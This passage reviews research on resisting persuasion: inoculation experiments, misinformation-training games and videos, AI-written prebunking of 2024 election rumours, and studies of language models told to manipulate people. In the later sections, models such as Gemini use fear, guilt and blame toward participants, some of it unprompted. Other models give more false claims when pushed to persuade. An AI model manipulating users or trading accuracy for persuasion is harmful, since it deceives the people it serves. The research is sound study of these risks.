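- Inoculation protected people about as well against objections it hadn't refuted as against those it had.
- Its effect didn't grow before it faded. It was about the same immediately and after a moderate delay, and declined after about two weeks.
- Resistance wasn't significantly greater in studies where inoculation made people feel more threatened.

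The first result is useful to campaigners, who can't predict every objection. It may differ from McGuire's because many later messages include an explicit warning as well as a refutation, and some also include supporting arguments.

The result on threat is harder to reconcile with the theory. If inoculation works only by making people feel threatened, which makes them counterargue, which in turn makes them resist, its correlation with resistance is the product of the correlations between successive steps:

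r = r₁ × r₂ × r₃.

A d of 0.42 corresponds to an r of about 0.21, so if the three correlations are equal, each must be about 0.59. That is stronger than the usual correlation between what people intend and what they do. Comparing whole studies is a crude way to look for such a relationship, but researchers would probably not keep missing one that strong. Either threat accounts for only part of the effect or the questionnaires measure threat badly.

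### Repeating the first experiment

Fransen, Rains and colleagues repeated McGuire and Papageorgis's experiment online with 679 Dutch students. The students read about two beliefs, that antibiotics have been very important to mankind and that investing in education is important. They read refutations, supporting arguments or nothing, rated both beliefs, and returned two to seven days later to read attacks on them.

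| Defence | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.2 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.4 |
| Refutation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.4 |

Students who had read refutations lost 0.82 points less than those who had read nothing, again a d of about 0.42. This effect is half the size Fransen and colleagues estimate for the original experiment.

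Fransen and colleagues define resistance as a smaller loss of belief, but part of the gain comes from where people started. Students who had read refutations began 0.22 points below those who had read nothing and finished 0.60 points above them. Compared with students who had read supporting arguments, they lost 1.00 point less but finished only 0.54 points higher. The choice of measure also affects the comparison between topics. Inoculation clearly reduced the loss for education but didn't reliably reduce it for antibiotics, while the gains in final belief were 0.69 points for education and 0.51 for antibiotics.

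The researchers didn't invite back the 188 students who rated either belief below 10 after the first session. If the refutations pushed more students below 10 than the other texts did, excluding those students would make inoculation look more effective than it is.

Refutations may well raise doubts in some readers, since they introduce objections that people might never have heard. In McGuire's experiment, students who read only a refutation, with no attack afterwards, averaged 11.30, more than a point below those who read nothing. Neither that difference nor the 0.22 in the Dutch study is statistically reliable, but both are in the same direction. If the cost is real, inoculation is worthwhile only when enough people will meet the attack. Let q be the share who will, b the benefit to them and c the cost to everyone else. Inoculation raises average belief if

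qb > (1 − q)c, or q > c / (b + c).

The threshold is 0.22 / 0.82, or 27%, with the Dutch figures and 34% with McGuire's. A health agency would therefore have good reason to refute a rumour that is spreading quickly, but should be cautious about refuting one that hardly anyone has heard.

### Issues on which people already disagree

McGuire doubted that his results would hold for controversial beliefs. Someone who knows others disagree with her already has a reason to look for arguments. She should find supporting arguments more useful than someone who holds a truism would, and she might avoid a text that reminds her how strong the other side's case is.

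The evidence on this is mixed. Pryor and Steinfatt (1978) found that for moderately accepted beliefs, such as that vehicle failure causes many traffic accidents, supporting arguments were as protective as refuting the objections people would later hear. For beliefs that people were neutral or slightly negative about, only refutation worked. But Szybillo and Heslin (1973) found that both gave some protection on a controversial marketing issue, although refutation worked better. *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion* (Quereshi and Strauss, 1980) also reports some success with a disputed belief when people had to defend it in a discussion.

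Pryor and Steinfatt also found that all the defences fully protected health beliefs of the kind McGuire had used, perhaps because people no longer took those beliefs for granted. Up to three-quarters of the students in McGuire's early tests had marked the top of the scale. When Vinson asked students about toothbrushing in 1978, only a quarter of the ratings were that high. In a pilot test for the Dutch study, none of the original beliefs reached an average of 13, the researchers' minimum for a truism.

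An inoculation message also works differently on disputed issues, because part of the audience already holds the opposing view. Suppose a health agency sends 100 parents a leaflet refuting two objections to a childhood vaccine. Seventy of them trust the vaccine, 20 are unsure and 10 think it is dangerous. The leaflet can inoculate the 70 who trust the vaccine. The 10 who think it is dangerous already believe the objections, so the leaflet attacks their view, and a later message against the vaccine will only repeat what they think. If the leaflet changes their minds, it has persuaded them rather than protected a belief they already held.

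A researcher who measures opinion only once, after the attack, can't separate the two effects, because

gap after the attack = gap before the attack + loss prevented.

In the Dutch study, this is 0.60 = −0.22 + 0.82 for refutation compared with no defence. With the vaccine leaflet, the gap before the attack could easily be positive, because the leaflet might win over some of the 20 who were unsure. The study would then report successful inoculation even if the leaflet had prevented no loss. Fransen and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Michael Pfau and Michael Burgoon as an example of measuring beliefs only after the attack. They recommend measuring beliefs before the inoculation, after it, and after the attack.

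Disagreement also makes the effect harder to detect. If opinions vary twice as widely as they do on a truism, a protective effect of 0.6 points is half as large when expressed as Cohen's d. Researchers who measure opinion once then need four times as many participants to detect it.

### Protecting a false belief

The method doesn't depend on the belief being true. After his experiment, McGuire told the students that he had written the texts as propaganda, without regard for the evidence, and that they shouldn't believe anything because of them. One belief he had protected was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis. Health authorities have since given up routine X-rays for the whole population. A student whose inoculation had lasted would have been harder to convince when the advice changed.

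A cult leader can inoculate his followers in the same way. He tells a new recruit that her family will say the group only wants her money, and gives her an innocent explanation for the donations. When her sister raises the subject, the recruit has an answer ready. She may trust the leader more because he predicted what her sister would say.

Propagandists were interested in this research from the beginning. During the Second World War, the US Army asked Carl Hovland and other psychologists how to stop soldiers from believing that the war would soon be over. In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis found that propaganda held up better against later counterpropaganda if it mentioned the other side's case. McGuire ran his experiments partly to find out why.

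Fransen and colleagues point out that games and videos about manipulation techniques work differently from McGuire's form of inoculation, because they don't strengthen a particular belief. As with forewarning, greater resistance after McGuire's form of inoculation doesn't show that people have become better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

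## Training people to recognise manipulation techniques

Refuting objections protects one belief at a time. A health agency that has answered two rumours about a vaccine has to start again when a third appears, and it can prepare people only for rumours it expects. Since the late 2010s, some psychologists have instead taught people to recognise techniques common in misleading messages, such as provoking outrage or blaming one group for a complicated problem. They kept McGuire's combination of a warning, a weakened example and a refutation, but they refute the technique rather than a particular claim. Someone who has learned to recognise scapegoating should notice it in a story about bankers or migrants, and her teachers don't have to establish whether either story is true.

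After training, people recognise manipulation techniques better when researchers ask about them. It is less clear whether they get better at telling reliable news from unreliable, because some of the apparent improvement comes from doubting everything more. There is also little evidence that they behave differently on social media.

### A game and five videos

Bad News is a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and chooses which invented stories to post to gain followers. She loses if her credibility meter falls to zero. She earns badges for six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Go Viral!, a related five-minute game, deals only with COVID-19 and covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

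Videos reach people who wouldn't play a game. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five cartoons of about 90 seconds each. The cartoons covered emotional language, scapegoating, personal attacks, incoherent arguments and false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. Viewers hear a warning that someone may try to mislead them, then an explanation of the technique, then harmless, funny examples.

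For each video, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,080 Americans to watch either that video or one about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts on scales from 1 to 7. Each post appeared in either a manipulative or a neutral version on the same subject. Every outcome except confidence was the difference between people's ratings of the manipulative posts and their ratings of the neutral ones. The table gives effect sizes (d) for two of the videos.

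| Outcome | Emotional language | Emotional language, repeated a year later | Scapegoating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the technique | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Confidence in judging manipulative posts | 0.50 | not measured | 0.35 |
| Telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Preferring to share neutral posts | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The last two figures for scapegoating could be due to chance. Viewers of that video became more confident in their judgements but didn't clearly get better at deciding which posts to trust. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that viewers had less to learn, because people who hadn't seen the video were already fairly good at spotting scapegoating.

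The effects on trust and sharing were about half as large as those on recognition, even though the posts contained the technique people had just learned about. Recognising a tactic doesn't always stop it from working, as Chan and Sengupta found with flattery.

The researchers also ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, the researchers showed a random 30% of them a headline and asked which technique it contained. Viewers gave 11,432 answers, and similar users who hadn't seen either video gave 11,200.

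The viewers did slightly better (h = 0.09). The measure h compares two percentages, and when both are near 50%, an h of 0.09 is a gap of about 4.5 points. The effect fell just short of an h of 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. It was 0.13 for false dichotomies but only 0.05 for emotional language. Viewers got better at spotting emotional language in headlines about a "horrific" TV show and an old person's "terrible" hospital care, but not in one about an airline's heartwarming deed.

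Even these small gains may not all come from the videos. Viewers could skip the advertisement, so those who got the question afterwards had chosen to keep watching, while the comparison group had not been selected in this way. Only about 4% of the viewers who should have seen the question answered it. Every headline also contained a manipulation technique, so someone who had just learned the phrase "emotional language" and would have picked it for any headline still got the answer right.

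### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to report one of them. Applied to news, it assumes that every item seems false to a reader to some degree. False items seem more false on average than true ones, but the bell curves for the two kinds of item overlap. The reader sets a cut-off and calls everything beyond it false. Her discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Her response bias depends on where she puts the cut-off.

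Let H be the share of false items she calls false and F the share of true items she calls false. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Suppose that before training she calls 80% of false items and 30% of true items false. Afterwards the figures are 90% and 45%.

- Before: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37
- After: d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.45) = 1.282 + 0.126 = 1.41

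She catches more false items, but her ability to tell them from true ones has barely changed. Her cut-off, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], has fallen from −0.16 to −0.58, so she now needs less evidence to call something false.

Whether that makes her better off depends on how much of what she reads is false. If 10 of every 100 items are false, she used to catch 8 of them and wrongly reject 27 true ones. Now she catches 9 and wrongly rejects about 40 true ones. Most people see far more true news than false. They also tend to be a little too suspicious already, according to figures from 67 papers compiled by Pfänder and Altay (2025) in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*. In 203 of 303 comparisons, people made more mistakes about true news than about false news.

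Subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't solve the problem. The gap falls from 50 points (80% minus 30%) to 45 (90% minus 45%), so by that measure she has got worse, even though d′ has risen slightly. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, object for this reason to the common practice of comparing average ratings of true and false items. The video experiments used scores of this type, but the neutral posts were so similar to the manipulative ones that a large change in score is hard to explain by suspicion alone.

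When people answer on a seven-point scale, researchers can treat each point as a cut-off. They calculate the share of true items and the share of false items that would pass each cut-off, plot the pairs and join them into a curve. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher reliability rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always rates true items above false ones. For the reader in the example, it rises from 0.83 to 0.84. A separate bias index runs from −1 (calls everything true) to 1 (calls everything false), and her score rises from 0.26 to 0.76.

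### Whether the games teach more than doubt

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied these measures to data from five earlier papers on Bad News and Go Viral!. The papers had mostly reported that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game, and two had left true headlines out of their main analysis or not reported them at all. These are some of the results:

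| Group | People | Discrimination (area) | Bias towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, first study | 13,564 | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Bad News, Basol and colleagues | 96 | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Control group, same experiment | 102 | 0.70 to 0.71 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Bad News, Maertens and colleagues | 58 | 0.88 to 0.88 | −0.16 to 0.14 |
| Control group, same experiment | 60 | 0.87 to 0.86 | −0.21 to −0.14 |
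| Go Viral! | 151 | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| Control group, same experiment | 235 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.08 to 0.11 |

People who played the training games became much more inclined to call news false. Their ability to tell true news from false changed little, and in the Go Viral! experiment it also rose in the control group, who had played Tetris. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games make people more suspicious of all news instead of better at judging it.

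The first study did find better discrimination, but its test items made that result likely. The researchers had invented the three false headlines, while the two true ones were about major events that many players already knew about. A player who has only become more suspicious will give a lower rating to an invented story but not to one she remembers from the news, so she will seem to have learned to tell true headlines from false ones.

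Still, the reanalysis is better evidence against a large gain than against a small one. Across all eight groups of players, the area rose by an average of about 0.02, while in the five control groups it hardly changed. Leaving out the first study barely changes that average. A rise of 0.02 corresponds to roughly 0.1 in d′, and groups of 58 or 96 people are far too small for detecting it reliably.

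In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of Canadian students each repeated one of the earlier experiments with more true items, with 353 participants in total. Playing Bad News reduced belief in false tweets by d = 0.58 and in true tweets by d = 0.51. The players were no better at telling true tweets from false ones than people who played Tetris.

The most encouraging result for the game came from India, where 1,002 people improved at telling true headlines from false ones (d = 0.45). But everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and a different set afterwards, so the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 other Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for half of them. Discrimination between true and false headlines was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and people didn't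 become reliably more suspicious either. Each set contained only two true headlines, so the test was noisy, and the study was too small to rule out a slight gain.

### Larger analyses with opposite answers

Two meta-analyses of inoculation experiments reached opposite conclusions. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more inclined to call news false. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pools 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reports that inoculation made people more inclined to call news false but did not improve their discrimination.

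Simchon and colleagues analysed only inoculation, while the preprint also covers media literacy lessons, reminders to think about accuracy, feedback, payments for correct answers and an exercise in writing letters to older people. Of these, only the payments improved discrimination without making people stricter, which suggests that part of what looks like a lack of skill is a lack of effort.

All the experiments that Simchon and colleagues pooled came from the research group that developed the modern form of inoculation. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, thinks this is the only good reason to doubt the result. If the group's false items have unusually clear signs of being false, training can improve people's scores without helping them much with ordinary news, and adding more experiments with similar items won't reveal the problem. Researchers tested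 the videos on posts they had written to contain the technique, and not all of those posts were false. An improvement on them mainly shows that people can apply a definition they have just learned. Real headlines are a harder test, because false ones don't always use the techniques and true ones sometimes do.

The statistical methods also differ. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham analysed each experiment separately, so they could easily miss a small gain that appeared in all of them. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effect in each experiment and the average effect at the same time, and can detect much smaller changes. The preprint is a network meta-analysis, which uses shared control groups to compare types of training that nobody has tested against each other. Those comparisons are fair only if the experiments on each type used similar participants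 and equally difficult items.

*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but its two outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it. Both would fall if people simply came to doubt everything, so even with this many participants, these outcomes can't establish whether prebunking helps people recognise manipulation.

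Pfänder and Altay are reanalysing individual participants' responses from many laboratories, which would reduce dependence on one group's items. By June 2025 they had included 13 experiments, none on inoculation, and described the answer as "not (yet) clear".

The results are compatible if training makes people slightly better at telling misleading content from reliable content, with a larger gain for the technique it covers than for news in general, and the games also make people more suspicious. The independent experiments by Graham and Seabrooke and their colleagues are consistent with a small gain from Bad News, but not with one large enough to matter much to a reader.

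### When honest messages use the same techniques

Looking for a manipulation technique helps people judge news only if the technique is more common in false stories than in true ones. If 10 of every 100 stories are false, and outraged language appears in 6 of those 10 and in 27 of the 90 true ones, it is twice as common in the false stories. But a reader who rejects all 33 stories that use it will be wrong about 27 of them. Players of Bad News earn one of their badges by setting groups against each other, but Seabrooke and colleagues cite research that found highly polarised coverage of COVID-19 in reputable newspapers.

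This is a particular problem with fear. The letter about bowel cancer that scared Ruth into taking a test was honest, but nobody could tell that from its wording without knowing something about the danger. Teaching techniques was attractive because nobody would have to settle the facts first, but with emotional appeals, people need the facts to tell whether the technique is being misused.

Practice with real examples may work better than rules. People can often tell true headlines from false ones without being able to say how, and Seabrooke and colleagues suggest training this ability by showing people many headlines and telling them after each one whether they were right. So far the gains are tiny. In an experiment by Leder and colleagues with 2,558 people, discrimination rose by d = 0.06 among those who did feedback exercises after playing Bad News, but not among those who only played.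 The preprint found no effect of feedback on discrimination or strictness.

Suspicion can also be selective. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) distinguish discrimination and the general cut-off from a third influence on people's judgements, the tendency to accept whatever suits their own side. A partisan who has learned about scapegoating might notice it only in the other party's posts. In the video experiments, the effects didn't depend consistently on people's politics, but the researchers had hidden who wrote each post, which removed the cue that Cohen's students followed.

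### How long the training lasts

Half of the people in the YouTube test answered within 18.4 hours of seeing the video, and the researchers couldn't follow them for longer. In experiments published in 2021, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed Bad News players for months. Players who were tested repeatedly still rated false headlines as less reliable after three months. Without those tests, the effect was gone after two months. The tests may have worked as boosters by reminding people of what they had learned.

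But the lasting effect may have been suspicion rather than skill. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, players who took repeated tests distinguished true from false items equally well before the game and across all the later tests (discrimination was 0.88), while their bias towards answering "false" rose from −0.16 to 0.14. A booster that prolongs this effect may only keep people suspicious.

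In 2025 Maertens and colleagues reported that the effects of text and video inoculation can last for about a month, while the effects of games fade sooner. Boosters designed to refresh people's memory of the training made the effects last longer. This suggests that much of the fading is ordinary forgetting, which agencies could counter with short reminders.

The preprint's follow-up results differ. Discrimination was better three to four weeks after the training, although people were also stricter. People are unlikely to have kept learning for weeks after a short lesson. Those who return for a second session may be more attentive than those who drop out, and few experiments run for that long.

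### From rating posts to scrolling past them

In most of these experiments, researchers point to a post and ask people about it. On social media, people have to remember the lesson without being prompted, while they are looking at something else. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed and could like or share posts as usual. Partway through, they watched either the video on emotional language or an unrelated one, then carried on scrolling.

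When the feed contained real tweets, the video had almost no effect on how much people liked or shared the emotional ones, or how long they looked at them. It also did not reduce sharing when the researchers filled the feed with invented posts using all five techniques from the videos. People shared fewer manipulative posts (d = 0.16) only when every post came from the earlier test of emotional language, and they still liked the manipulative posts just as often.

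The failure with real tweets is less damaging than it looks, because an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative and avoiding them all would be a mistake. The result with invented posts is more serious, because some of those posts did contain the technique. People apparently didn't apply what they had learned when posts using the other four techniques were mixed in. Forewarning failed similarly when people had something else to do between the warning and the message.

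McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*. In their experiment with 2,430 people in the UK, inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts on a simulated platform, and did so more than labelling the posts as false. So the training can affect what people do as well as how they rate content, though the drop in engagement could again come from general caution.

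Neither experiment measured whether the posts changed anyone's mind. A person might share a frightening story without believing it, or scroll past it and remember the claim. To find out whether high scores on headlines predict resistance to persuasion, researchers would have to train people, show them a persuasive message, and measure their beliefs before and after, but most research on manipulation techniques only collects ratings.

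### AI-written answers to election rumours

An experiment led from the California Institute of Technology did include such a message, although it returned to refuting particular claims. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write refutations of rumours about the 2024 US presidential election. The main drawback of McGuire's method is that every rumour needs a new refutation, but an AI system can write one in seconds. In earlier work, the researchers had developed the model's instructions, asked experts to review its drafts, and found no sign that its articles worked less well than human ones.

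In the two weeks before the election, the researchers surveyed 5,432 registered voters. They randomly assigned each person to rumours on one topic, either non-citizens voting in Arizona and Nevada, or dead or impossibly old people on the voter rolls. They also randomly assigned each person to read either a refutation or AI-written material on a neutral subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two short published articles that made the false claims, and rated their agreement with each claim from 0 to 10.

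The published articles moved people about 0.19 points towards the rumours if they had read the neutral material, and about 0.13 points away if they had read a refutation. The estimated difference was 0.32 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.21 to 0.43), with similar results for Democrats, independents and Republicans. In a second survey after the election, about a week later for most people, the difference was 0.20 points (0.05 to 0.35).

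The refutations closed very little of the gap between the parties, since Republicans began at about 7.0 and Democrats at about 2.5. But people had just read real articles arguing the other way, which is closer to an actual persuasion attempt than rating a headline.

The refutations also reduced belief in the rumours people hadn't been assigned to, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 later. Oddly, this effect was larger than the effect on the rumours the refutations addressed. One likely reason is that people had read no articles promoting the other rumours, so their belief in them hadn't been raised again.

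Since every claim in the survey was false, the result doesn't show whether people became better at judging claims about elections or just less willing to believe that anything had gone wrong. They might also have dismissed a true report of a mistake in the voter rolls. Their confidence that the national vote would be counted accurately rose by 0.16 points, so they hadn't become generally cynical. After the election, that gain was no longer distinguishable from zero, and people's confidence depended much more on whether their candidate had won.

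About 88% of the participants used a chatbot that went through the rumours one at a time and answered questions. The rest read the same arguments in an article. The chatbot didn't clearly reduce belief in the rumours more than the article did. Only 624 people were in the article group, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But an agency that wants to answer a rumour quickly has little reason so far to build a chatbot instead of publishing an article.

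## Fear, guilt and group appeals made by AI systems

Researchers have used a language model to refute election rumours, but they could just as easily have told it to spread them by frightening people, making them feel guilty or blaming another group. When Google DeepMind told a model to manipulate people about politics, the model used far more fear, guilt and blame but wasn't reliably more persuasive. Other models changed political opinions most when they made many factual claims, although more of those claims were then false. Companion chatbots can keep people talking after they have said goodbye, mostly by making them curious.

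### A model with a hidden goal

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In each country, one experiment was about public policy, one about finance and one about health. The Google DeepMind researchers tested their own company's model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. For some in Britain, the policy was police use of live facial recognition in public places. About a third then turned over six cards with arguments for one side. The rest discussed the policy with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing that it had instructions to move them towards one side. For half of them, the instructions gave Gemini only this goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. For the other half, the instructions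 also told it to use particular manipulative techniques.

Afterwards, participants rated the policy again. They could also sign a petition and donate some of their £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could spend their bonus on a trial. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

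Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative techniques, which they call cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- pressure to conform
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception or memory

This definition of an appeal to fear is narrower than the usual one. It covers only exaggerated or invented dangers, so an honest letter about bowel cancer wouldn't count.

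On public policy, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was given only a side to argue for. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning other groups and appeals to guilt. A model may therefore manipulate people without being told to, but these figures don't show how much of this comes from having a side to argue for. Simulated conversations, in which a second language model played the participant, give some idea. Cues appeared in 1.9% of replies when the model was told only to help the participant decide, 22.3% when it had a side to argue for and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. Cues were more than twice as common with simulated participants as with real people, so probably only the ranking of the three conditions applies to real conversations.

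These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encounter manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) notes that the research measured what the model can do and didn't test the safeguards around its output.

### What the manipulation added

The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. A belief counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the model's way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. It counted as reversed if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

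| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: preference reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
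| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: preference reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy topics, talking to Gemini changed more beliefs and produced more signatures than reading the cards, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. The instructions to manipulate did not significantly change any of the four outcomes.

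This doesn't rule out an effect of manipulation on political beliefs. Among people who started on the other side, the estimated gain from the manipulative instructions was about 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to 10. The comparison group also encountered some manipulation. If the cues were scattered at random over five replies, at least one would appear in 84% of the conversations with manipulative instructions and 37% of the others.

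Outside politics, the instructions to manipulate made Gemini significantly better at strengthening people's preferences between funds, and better at both strengthening and reversing their preferences between supplements. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked their counting method only on that subject, so the extra persuasion in health might have come from manipulation or from a livelier conversation. People who discussed supplements rated the model told to manipulate 3.2 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the model given only a goal 2.7. The goal-only model was also worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. The researchers suggest that safety training made Gemini stick closely to its script on health, and that the cards worked unusually well because they looked like reviews from other users.

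People in India differed from those in the UK and the US on 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy experiments, for instance, they strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act. Akbulut and colleagues cite this as a reason to test models for manipulation wherever they will be used. That is sensible, but these comparisons combined people who had talked to Gemini with people who had only read cards. They show that responses to persuasion or to the tasks differ by country, but not that Gemini manipulates people in some countries more successfully.

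### Why fear went with less persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs about policy in conversations where Gemini had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it had maligned another group or made them doubt the information around them. None of the cues they examined was significantly related to signing petitions or giving money.

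These relationships can be statistically significant and still be weak. Each belief outcome has data from about 1,000 to 1,350 conversations, so a correlation of around 0.06 is enough to reach significance, even though it accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation. The researchers also tested several cues against four outcomes, apparently without adjusting for the number of tests.

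More importantly, Gemini chose when to use each cue, possibly based on how the conversation was going. Suppose 100 open-minded people and 100 stubborn people talk to a model, and 60% of the open-minded people and 20% of the stubborn ones change their minds whatever the model says. The model appeals to fear with only 20 of the open-minded people, because they soon agree with it, but with 60 of the stubborn ones, because they keep objecting.

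| | People | Changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Model used fear | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Model didn't use fear | 120 | 56 (47%) |

Fear has no effect in this example, but it seems to make persuasion much less likely. Even if fear had persuaded five more people, the figure in the first row would be only 36%, and using fear would still look like a mistake.

The same problem could make maligning other groups look more effective than it is. An American discussing work requirements for Medicaid might complain that claimants are lazy, and Gemini might join in. If her support for the requirements then grows, the reason may be that she disliked claimants from the start. The choice of policy could matter too, since topics differ in whether they offer an obvious group to blame and in how easily people change their minds about them.

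Fear and guilt may still have put people off. Fear appeals tend to work less well when people can't see how to avoid the danger, and guilt appeals when they blame the reader. Readers of a health leaflet can get a vaccination or a test, but someone frightened about facial recognition can do little beyond signing a petition. The correlations fit this explanation and the one about stubborn participants equally well.

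The comparison between the two sets of instructions avoids this problem because of random assignment, but the instructions changed all the cues at once. If maligning a group makes people easier to persuade and fear makes them harder to persuade, the two effects could cancel out, and the instructions would seem to have no effect. To separate the effects, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to a model that uses fear and others to a model that makes the same factual case without it.

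They would also need a reliable way to recognise fear in a conversation. Another language model counted the cues in this study. It was right on 95% of clear examples labelled by experts, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set made up mostly of borderline replies. Much of the difficulty comes from the definitions, because people who disagree about facial recognition will often disagree about whether Gemini exaggerated the technology's dangers. Random errors in the counts would make any real relationship between a cue and persuasion look weaker.

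### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), randomly assigned the persuader's strategy. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared people a model had tried to persuade with people who had no such conversation.

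In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible, and it moved people by 8.3 points. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. No other strategy, including storytelling, beat the basic instruction by more than 1.4 points. Moral reframing, which appeals to values the listener already holds, did significantly worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's own experiences and listens without judging them.

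This is a setback for moral reframing, which had changed conservatives' views on the environment in experiments with written messages. But the result may reflect the models' limits more than a flaw in the method. A model has to infer someone's values from a few typed sentences and may get them wrong. A model told to talk about values may also give less evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information explains much of the difference. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that instructions that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive (r = 0.77). They compared only eight instructions, so the confidence interval for that correlation is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Across all the versions they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation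 in persuasion.

The random assignment shows that the instruction to use facts increased persuasion, but it doesn't show that the facts themselves caused the increase. A model that lists a lot of evidence may also sound more confident or expert. Still, giving more evidence was among the most reliable choices in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of ordinary messages.

Personalising the model's arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. In some conversations the model was given the person's opinion and the reasons for it, and in some it had also been trained on details such as age, gender and party. Together, these forms of personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64). With the methods tested, a campaign can therefore expect only a small gain from having a model adjust its arguments to each voter's group. This doesn't rule out a larger effect from telling voters where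 their party stands, as Cohen did.

The extra claims were less accurate. Across all the experiments, fact-checking by another language model rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the figure fell when the most persuasive models concentrated on information:

| Model | Accurate claims, facts and evidence | Accurate claims, other instructions |
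|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, version of March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

When instructed to use facts, this version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. By these percentages, a user would have read nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and always sent that reply. Across two openly available models, one small and one large, this increased persuasion by an average of 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

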